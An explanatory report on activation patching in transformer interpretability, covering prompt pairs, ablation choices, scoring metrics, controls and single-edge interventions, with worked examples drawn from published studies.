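# Activation patching: tracing a computation to a few edges of a transformer, and why one edge is often not enough

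## Transformers as graphs of components and edges

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given output. A researcher runs the network on one input and records its internal values, called activations, then runs it on a second input and overwrites some of its activations with the recorded ones partway through. If the output shifts towards that of the first run, the overwritten part carried something the output depends on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithms a trained network has learned. Researchers mostly use it on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

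Researchers also patch single connections between parts, and they sometimes conclude from these tests that a computation runs through one particular place in the model. To understand that conclusion and what would make it false, we need to know what a transformer contains and what "connection" means inside it.

### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. To compute these scores, it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. At first, each vector encodes only the token and its position in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector.

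A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP block. The heads run side by side, and each one takes information from the vectors at earlier positions and adds it to the vector at the current position. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time and brings in nothing from the others. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the arrangement as

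$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the attention heads add and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the MLP block adds. Repeated over all layers, the equation makes the final vector a plain sum: the token's encoding plus the output of every head and every MLP block at that position.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A component "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map to it and "writes" by adding its result back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, whereas a head often works with only 64 or 128, so different heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering.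 What a component writes stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it by writing the negative.

An attention head computes a query at the position where it writes, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. How well the query matches each key determines that position's weight, and the head adds the weighted mix of values to the residual stream. Changing the queries or keys therefore changes which positions the head draws on, while changing the values changes what it takes from the same positions.

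### Two kinds of edge

Because the stream is a sum, one can split the input of any component into the parts that earlier components wrote. The model then becomes a graph whose nodes are the heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the output. An edge runs from an earlier component to a later one that reads what it wrote. The two need not be in neighbouring layers, since a term that a head adds in layer 2 is still in the sum at layer 9. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) explains that many researchers therefore include edges between distant layers. Its graph of GPT-2 small, an often-studied 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has about 32,000 edges. Choosing different nodes, such as individual neurons or a separate node for each token position, changes both the number of edges and what counts as one edge.

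An edge of this sort is a component edge, which links a writer and a reader through the residual stream of a single position. Information moves between positions only through attention, and "edge" can also mean an attention edge, the connection by which one token position reads from another at a given layer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, use "edge" in this second sense when they test a connection at layer 22 from the token stating the current situation to the position where the model predicts the next one.

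Cutting a component edge removes what one head or block passes to another, but leaves everything else that travels between the same positions. Cutting an attention edge removes everything that passes between two positions at that layer, whichever components wrote it, but leaves the same heads free to work elsewhere in the text. A single decisive attention edge may therefore include several component edges, and a decisive component edge may operate at many positions.

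Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They keep the component graph but give each position its own nodes, with separate edges for the query, key and value of a head. They point out two problems with adding up an edge's importance over all positions, as automatic search methods usually do. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total near zero, and an edge with small effects everywhere can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. In GPT-2 small, on one completion task, letting opposite effects cancel changed about 17% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, compared with about 4% from changing the sample of prompts.

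### Patching a sentence with two names

The standard worked example is indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, which can be found by choosing the name that has appeared only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

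Finding which heads contribute to the model's answer requires a second prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer and leaves the rest of the sentence the same. The researcher then runs the model three times. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the researcher saves the output of every head. The corrupted run uses the changed prompt, and the researcher records the model's prediction. The patched run uses the changed prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one head with its saved value from the clean run.

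Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 3.5 logits in the clean run and trails by 3.5 in the corrupted run. If "Mary" trails by only 1 in the patched run, that one head has brought back 2.5 of the 7 logits. Repeating the procedure for all 144 heads gives a map of the heads that respond to the difference between the prompts. (The swap also works in the opposite direction, with corrupted values in a clean run, and the two directions can disagree.)

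Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. For example, a head that detects that the sentence calls for a name gives much the same output in both runs, so patching it changes little, even if the completion depends heavily on it.

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven classes. In the main line of the computation, "duplicate token" heads at the second "John" attend back to the first and mark the name as repeated. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) move this information to the last position and write it into the queries of the "name mover" heads. The name movers then attend more to "Mary" than to "John" and copy the name they attend to into the output. Much of the evidence for this account concerns edges. The team used a technique they named path patching, which replaces a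 head's output only along its direct paths to a chosen receiver. This showed that the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries.

### Where the method came from

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought mediation analysis from causal inference to language models. Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the paper's example, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects their recovery. In a language model, a neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of that shift passes through one component, Vig and colleagues kept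 "nurse" in the text and set the component to its value on the "man" prompt. They found that much of the effect passed through relatively few components. Some components amplified one another's effects, so the results of single patches cannot simply be added up.

The next step was to ask what a location stores. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, imagine a network that adds three numbers, and a hypothesis that a certain location stores the sum of the first two. The test is to run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activation at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is correct, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They call this swap an interchange intervention. It is a much more demanding test than checking whether the output changes at all, because the output has to change from 6 to exactly 12.

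Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added random noise to the subject of sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and then restored one internal state at a time, a procedure they called causal tracing. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. MLP blocks in the middle layers contributed most at that token. Because of this result, the team rewrote the weights of one such block to change a fact, for instance to associate the Space Needle with Paris.

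Later in 2022, work by Wang and colleagues shifted researchers' focus from components to the paths between them. The older names "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" are still used for what this report calls activation patching.

### Circuits, routes and updates in several steps

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model that is responsible for some behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define it more cautiously, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Under this definition, different subgraphs can be circuits for the same task, and they argue that this is often the case.

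A route is a narrower idea, a named set of edges through which a particular effect is thought to pass. The route is frozen if the researcher fixes the set before scoring the data that test it, so that nobody can improve the result afterwards by adding another edge. An effect is concentrated if cutting one edge removes nearly all of it, and distributed if only cutting several together does. Shih and colleagues defined "nearly all" beforehand as 80% for a single edge and accepted less for a fixed set of edges, because holding a shared pathway to the single-edge standard would reject a real pathway. As they acknowledge, these cutoffs are conventions, much like a significance level in statistics.

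The sentence about Mary and John takes several stages of processing, but nothing in the story changes that the model would have to keep track of. Other tasks are different. Put an apple in Box 0 and give three instructions: move the apple to Box 1, move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3, move the contents of Box 3 to Box 2. The apple goes from 0 to 1 to 3 to 2, and the effect of each instruction depends on where the one before left the apple. Exchange the first two instructions and it ends up in Box 1. This is a multi-step update, a computation that applies successive operations to a state, each to the result of the one before:

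$$s_t = m_t\, s_{t-1}$$

with $s_t$ the state after step $t$ and $m_t$ the operation at that step. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested models on stories of this kind, with seven boxes and instructions to put, remove and move objects. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used a more abstract version, in which a series of reshufflings rearranges a set of objects.

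A person would probably follow the apple from box to box, but a transformer does not have to. The models that Tang and colleagues examined combine the relevant facts in parallel at the last token, after the question has named a box. Li and colleagues found models that combine neighbouring reshufflings into larger ones, with no sign of a step-by-step simulation. A correct final answer therefore does not show that the model ever represented the apple as being in Box 3.

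If a model writes the apple's current box at some token and computes the next box from it, the update might depend on one attention edge, and cutting that edge would stop the apple's next location from following its present one. Or the location might pass through several layers while the instruction arrives through another edge, so that only cutting the whole set has a large effect. There may also be no fixed set of edges that explains the update, because the model never held the intermediate location, because the edges vary from story to story, or because other components compensate when a researcher cuts one. The type of task is not enough to tell whether the evidence will justify crediting an update to one edge, a fixed set, or neither. Shih and colleagues got different answers for two tasks that differ only in the rule for updating one hidden bit.

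If an update is distributed over several edges, a monitor that reads only one of them can miss it. When that edge carries only a quarter of the effect on the apple's location, the model can go on to compute from a location that the monitor never detects. Editing the value on that edge causes a related problem, because the old location still arrives through the other edges and the model may work from two conflicting values. Treating a concentrated update as distributed is also a mistake, because it means interfering with edges that have other functions.

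Tang and colleagues found that when models read "remove the jar from Box 2", they attach a tag to the jar that suppresses it as an answer, whichever box is asked about. The models do not keep a record of Box 2's contents that an editor could change. Knowing this mechanism let Tang and colleagues predict errors that existing tests had missed, which they confirmed and partly repaired by cancelling the tag.

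## Choosing the prompts, the replacement values and the score

Before patching, the researcher chooses two prompts, the run to alter, a replacement for the original activation, and a score for the change in output. Any of these choices can change which parts of the model look important.

### Two prompts that differ in one fact

A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The activations in that run encode the landmark, but also that the text is English and that it states where something is. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, the second prompt determines which of these the experiment can find. With "The Louvre is in", patching locates the parts that handle the landmark and recall its city. With the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", it locates where the model represents the language of the text, but it may miss the parts that recall the city, since both runs could use them in the same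 way. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the parts that select which fact about the Colosseum to recall. If the two prompts differ in both landmark and language, the researcher can't tell from the scores which difference a part responds to.

Even within one task, there are several ways to corrupt a prompt. Adapted to the sentence about the drink, where the names run "Mary and John … John", the options that Heimersheim and Nanda list include these:

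| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now "John", which stands second | The value and the position of the right name |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now "John", which stands first, as "Mary" did | The value of the right name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whether the model has noticed a repeated name |
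| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names | Every part that depends on the names |

The choice of corruption affects which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", patching single heads found one of the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They recommend trying several corruptions. Heimersheim and Nanda add that small changes to the prompt suit exploration because they narrow down what each component tracks, but confirming a finished circuit requires prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

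The corrupted prompt usally calls for a different answer from the original, but a pair with the same answer can be more revealing. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studied how models pick up a rule from examples made of arbitrary tokens. Under one rule the third token repeats the first (ABA), and under the other it repeats the second (ABB). Suppose one prompt teaches ABA and ends with "sun hat", so the answer is "sun". Its partner swaps the first two tokens everywhere, so it teaches ABB and ends with "hat sun", and the answer is still "sun". If a head carries the rule, patching its output from the first prompt into the second should push the model towards "hat". A head that merely copies the answer cannot have this effect, because the answer to both prompts is "sun".

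Both prompts also need the same number of tokens, or a given position will hold different words in the two runs. Wessel used only words that the model reads as single tokens, and checked the length of every prompt. Wessel then kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly. A stricter filter, requiring 90% confidence in the right answer, would have removed nearly all the pairs for two of the three models when the prompt had few examples. Either filter is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion to prompts that the model can solve.

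Some tasks have no good partner prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that researchers must invent a new way to match prompts for each task, and have mostly worked on toy tasks where this is easy.

### Noising and denoising

The clean and corrupted runs can be reused for every patch, but each new head or edge needs its own patched run.

Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the clean answer. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the original values were necessary to maintain that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two tests differ with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In layer 0, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In layer 1, a neuron responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit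 of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words.

Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion, so all of them are necessary. Denoising the head alone does not restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron alone does, even though the neuron depends on the head, because its saved value already includes the effect of the head's output. Denoising a late component in effect denoises everything that fed into it.

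The same holds for edges. In this model, denoising the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the answer. To keep the answer while noising everything else, we have to leave those two paths and the path from the head to the neuron clean. So if restoring one edge restores the answer, we learn that enough information can pass through it, but very little about what happens upstream. Noising tests whether the answer depends on that edge, though it can miss a dependence when another component can take over.

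The labels "noising" and "denoising" are arbitrary when neither prompt in a pair is a damaged version of the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses 160 such pairs, which contrast short and long time horizons. Noising in one direction is therefore the same operation as denoising in the other, so the study reports the two directions separately and does not treat them as measures of a single circuit's necessity and sufficiency.

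Experimenters must also choose how many layers to patch at once. In studying factual recall, Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the joint patch was 1.40 times that of the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. A strong peak from such a window reflects the joint effect of its layers, each of which may have little effect alone.

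### What to put in place of the original activation

Noising can use replacement values other than those from a matched prompt. The simplest alternative is zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros. If a head's output is never close to zero in normal use, later layers then receive an input unlike those they received in training. Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of prompts, which removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt. Some researchers use the term for a random prompt from the same task, and others use it for the matched corrupted prompt.

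Meng and colleagues' causal tracing uses Gaussian noise instead of a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping the key words for similar ones. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise again produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, but with swapped words the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

They suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal operation as well as removing information, and the behavior of the name movers gave some support for this. On clean prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they behave normally, with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers, recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. On some arithmetic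 tasks, however, swapping words gave sharper peaks than adding noise, so noise does not always exaggerate.

Li and Janson explain such disagreements by separating two effects of a replacement value. It deletes information about the prompt, which is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" later layers by supplying false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives signals that contradict each other. Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the activation of a component $A$ with the constant that does the least harm:

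$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. Because $a^*$ is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any of them. Zeros and means are also constants, so they cannot do less harm than the best constant. A value from a random prompt does an average amount of harm over many constants, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. Any extra harm from these methods must therefore be spoofing.

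By this measure, there is a lot of spoofing. On the task with two names, for the median head or MLP block, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1% of that of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of random resampling and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. For values from matched prompts, the figure was 88.9%, and they ranked the components in nearly the same order as optimal ablation did (a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeros). This is a good reason to use matched prompts where they exist. When Li and Janson hid the subject of factual prompts with an optimal constant instead of noise, the results also separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly. One group of five attention layers recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise, while the average recovery from layers that seemed unimportant fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

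The drawback is that the constants must be fitted, and ablating many components together means fitting many constants together. These constants cannot carry information about a particular prompt, but they can bias the model towards answers that are common in the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that swapping a whole recorded state between two prompts avoids this problem because it requires no fitting.

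The choice of replacement value can reverse the conclusion about a whole circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the sentence with two names. They measured its faithfulness, or how well it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The original score was 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores, resampled values gave lower scores than mean values, and some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

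Miller and colleagues also show that whether an edge belongs to a circuit can depend on the replacement value. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a program instead of trained, that outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling the edge changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Setting the edge to zero removes the position information, which makes the edge essential. Three search algorithms had failed earlier tests on this model because they used resampling while the reference answer assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both, all three algorithms found the circuit perfectly. Both answers are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether working out positions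 counts as part of the task.

Later work is divided on how much this matters. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) favours mean ablation because it gives circuits that leave out much less of what contributes than those from activation patching. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, and replaced the values on the removed edges with values from corrupted prompts. When means were used instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation dropped to an accuracy of 0.00, while a third still reached 0.92. But Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached the same conclusions with zeros as with means across six tasks and five models.

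The amount removed may explain the difference. Senthil Kumar's tests keep a few dozen or a few hundred edges and replace thousands, whereas Li and Subramani remove only the components that rank in the top 10% on most prompts. Senthil Kumar also suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of ablated edges. If so, a test that cuts one edge should be less sensitive than a test of a whole circuit, but the edge that carries positions is a reason not to rely on that. Repeating a single cut with a second kind of replacement value takes little extra work.

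### Scoring the change

The usual score is the normalised logit difference, which *Whose Effect Is It?* still describes as standard in November 2026. Let $LD$ be the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. For denoising, the score is

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 3 in the clean run, trails by 1 in the corrupted run (so $LD = -1$), and leads by 2 in the patched run. Then

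$$R = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

and the patch has restored three quarters of the gap. For noising, the researcher measures from the other end: if corrupting one edge in the clean run lowers the lead from 3 to 2, it has removed 1 of 4 logits, or 0.25.

Subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything that raises both equally, such as a head that raises the logits of all names by the same amount. Each component of a transformer also adds its output to a running sum, so a head that always adds 1 to Mary's lead in logits gets about the same credit whatever the other heads add. Its effect on probabilities can vary much more. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

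Another common score is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The effect of a patch is the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run minus the patched run's divergence from the clean run.

The three scores can differ for the same patch. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, leads of 3, −1 and 2 would give "Mary" probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88%. With the same normalisation as before, the patch scores 0.75 on logit difference, about 0.90 on probability and about 0.97 on KL divergence. The last two saturate, so adding another logit to the lead hardly changes them once "Mary" is well ahead. With a cutoff of 80%, like the one Shih and colleagues set for a single edge, this patch would fail on logit difference and pass on the other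 two.

Scoring by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, such as the two "negative name mover" heads in GPT-2 small. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and they missed one of the two heads. With three unrelated names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both. They still detected both with logit difference. The choice of score can also change where a fact seems to be stored. With swapped subjects in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

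KL divergence covers the entire output, which is useful when a patch could change more than two answers. But *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that an edge can score highly even when patching it moves the output away from both the clean and corrupted runs. The paper also tested a directional version, the divergence from the corrupted run minus the divergence from the clean run. The results were similar to those from logit difference, so the paper kept logit difference as its main score.

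Logit difference can be misleading, especially in denoising. The model favours the wrong answer in the corrupted run, so a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial repair. In the example above, a patch that removed the preference for either name would move the difference from −1 to 0 and score 0.25 without restoring anything. Measuring each answer separately addresses this problem. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* does so by reporting the log-probability of both answers.

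The score can also go above 1. If the patched run in the example reached a lead of 4, the score would be 1.25. This can happen when a circuit includes the heads that help and leaves out those that hinder, so a score near 1 may hide omissions whose effects cancel out. In one set of Senthil Kumar's circuits, recovery ranged from 0.53 to 1.25, with a median of 0.95. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, does not cap such scores at 1. It also checks that the clean and corrupted runs differ enough to keep the denominator from approaching zero.

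Small denominators can badly distort an average of ratios. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and a circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging before dividing gives 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 540%. In Miller and colleagues' data, single prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, and the circuit that looked faithful on average did not match the model on many prompts.

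Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can make an edge look more decisive than it is. If "Mary" leads by only 0.5 logits, cutting an edge that contributes 0.6 makes the answer wrong, even if many other edges contribute as much. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous scores for exploration, but accept accuracy for confirming a circuit.

### Controls

A large score can still come from something other than the proposed mechanism. One way to check is a matched control, an intervention of the same kind and size that should have no effect if the claim is right. Wessel used two controls in experiments that patched activations from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts to study the ABA and ABB rules. In the proposed circuit, some heads first turn tokens into variables, "symbolic induction" heads then continue the pattern in those variables, and retrieval heads finally find the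 actual token.

The first control replaces the donor, the prompt that supplies the activations, with one that follows the same rule but shares no tokens with the target. Whatever survives cannot depend on particular words. The second patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. These are the accuracies for the ABA rule, on 200 prompts per condition:

| Patch | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
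|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| Whole circuit | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Induction heads, matched donor | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Induction heads, donor with other tokens | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| Random heads | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |

Patching random heads made Gemma worse, so its improvement does not come from patching just any heads. In Llama, patching random heads raised accuracy by 7 points, a fifth of the gain from patching the whole circuit, though with 200 prompts some of that may be chance. When the donor prompt had different tokens, patching the induction heads still gave about 69% of the original gain in Gemma, 52% in Qwen and all of it in Llama.

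That last result does not meet Wessel's stated criterion that the matched donor must beat both controls before the effect is attributed to the circuit. In Llama's induction heads, the matched donor only ties with the donor that has other tokens. Wessel reasonably takes the tie as evidence that these heads carry the rule independently of the words, but on that reading the donor with other tokens is no longer a negative control. It should fail if the claim is that the heads pass on a particular answer and succeed if the claim is that they pass on a rule, so the researcher has to say beforehand which claim is being tested.

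Wessel also patched prompts that contained no examples, only two tokens to continue. Given the same prompt, Gemma tended to repeat the first token with an ABA donor and the second with an ABB donor. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. General damage to the model would not favor the first token with one donor and the second with the other, so this comparison is more convincing than the one with random heads.

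Li and Subramani matched their random controls by type as well as number, so that a circuit with many MLP blocks competes with a random set that has equally many. They define the necessity of a circuit as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{control removed}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit removed}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{full model}}}$$

Most circuits of heads and MLP blocks passed this test. Li and Subramani then removed circuits that belonged to other tasks. For circuits found with one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, because the circuits shared most of their MLP blocks. Removing a component can therefore do more damage than removing random components because the model uses it for many tasks.

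## Patching or cutting a single edge

Overwriting a head's output changes the input of every later component that reads it, including those with no part in the task. Researchers can avoid some of these side effects by changing only what one later component receives from the head.

### Swapping one term in the receiver's input

In the clean run, a receiver $r$ reads the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. Call this sum $x_r$. One of its terms is the output $m_s$ of the sender $s$. To patch the component edge from $s$ to $r$, the researcher takes out the clean term and puts in the one from the corrupted run:

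$$x_r^{\text{patched}} = x_r^{\text{clean}} - m_s^{\text{clean}} + m_s^{\text{corrupted}}$$

Every other receiver still gets $m_s^{\text{clean}}$. Receiver $r$ recomputes its output from the edited sum, and later layers run as usual with its new output. To ablate the edge, the researcher replaces the last term with zero or an average.

Li and Janson identify an edge by its sender, its receiver and which of the receiver's inputs it feeds. They specify the input because a head's queries, keys and values are separate inputs, and a researcher can corrupt one without corrupting the others.

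Suppose a sender S outputs 2 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Receiver A multiplies that value by 3, receiver B multiplies it by −2, and the model's output is the sum of the two results.

| Intervention | A | B | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −4 | 2 | – |
| Patch the node S | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Patch the edge S→A | 3 | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Patch the edge S→B | 6 | −2 | 4 | +2 |

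S contributes strongly to the output through A and counteracts that contribution through B. The two effects mostly cancel, so patching the whole node shows only a small effect. They add up exactly to the node's effect because this example is linear, which a real transformer is not.

Real models complicate the swap in two ways. First, most transformers rescale a component's input to a standard size before the component uses it, so changing one term can slightly strengthen or weaken all the others. Second, an attention layer joins the results of its heads end to end and then multiplies them by a shared matrix, which mixes them into the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that when the sender is a single head, the intervention has to come before this multiplication. Afterwards, every channel of the output can contain contributions from all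 the heads, so zeroing "the slice for head 3" removes a little of every head's contribution. The paper's example of this mistake comes from its audit of an existing implementation.

### Blocking attention between two positions

An attention edge needs a different intervention. A head at position $i$ computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$ that it can read, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted sum of the values $v_j$:

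$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Setting one attention score to minus infinity makes its exponential zero, so the head no longer reads from that position. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls this attention knockout and uses it to study when information about the subject of a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" reaches the last token, where the model predicts "Apple".

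The attention weights must still add up to 1, so masking one position raises the weights of the others. If a head's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, masking the first position changes them to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Masking a position with weight $a$ multiplies each remaining weight by $1/(1-a)$, which is 2.5 here, so the other connections are amplified most when the mask removes an edge that the head used heavily.

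To see how much this can matter, compare masking with value zeroing, which leaves the weights alone and sets only the value from the blocked position to zero. Take the same three weights, with single numbers as values:

| Values at the three positions | Intact output | First position masked | First value set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the edge supplies 60% of the head's output, but masking it has no effect because the other positions supply the same thing. In the second row, the edge supplies nothing, and masking it more than doubles the output. The general formulas explain both results. For a blocked position with weight $a$ and value $v$, the output $o$ changes by

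$$\Delta o_{\text{mask}} = \frac{a\,(o - v)}{1-a}, \qquad \Delta o_{\text{zero}} = -a\,v$$

Masking measures how far a position's value is from the head's weighted average, while zeroing measures how far it is from zero. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same form as masking when they estimate how much a model's attention to an image contributes to each word it writes. Their formula compares each image position with the head's weighted average and divides by one minus the blocked weight.

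Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, used both interventions on a robot-control model that plans 50 actions at a time, each represented by a token. Earlier work had found that the first and last action tokens receive extra attention. Across 250 paired episodes of simulated kitchen tasks, masking these two tokens and zeroing their values each changed the success rate by less than 4 percentage points. Giving their values the direction they had in a different scene lowered it by 3.2 to 7.2 points, and doing the same to two tokens between them lowered it by 28.4 points. Cutting an edge (deletion) and patching it (spoofing) can therefore give different results, because a model may work without the information an edge carries but still fail when that information is false.

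Researchers can also patch an attention edge without changing any weights. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, replaces a head's output $o$ with

$$o + \sum_{j \in J} a_j\,(v_j^{\text{new}} - v_j)$$

where $J$ is the set of positions to patch and $v_j^{\text{new}}$ is the value from the other run. This changes what the head copies from those positions and nothing else. Patching a key instead changes the head's score for that position, and through the softmax all its other weights. In this model, groups of four heads share their keys, so the study recomputes the scores of one head and leaves the shared keys as they are. Otherwise a patch meant for one head would alter four.

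Geva and colleagues' mask is much broader, because it applies to every head in a layer. They also masked neighbouring layers together, nine at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, so each blocked position lost 225 connections to the last token. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. They concluded that the last token receives information about the relation ("is owned by") first and about the subject later. The evidence for this order is good, but it comes from bands of layers, so it doesn't show which individual edges matter. A mask also stops only direct transfer in the layers it covers, so information still reaches the last token if it crossed between the two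 positions earlier or moved to a third token first.

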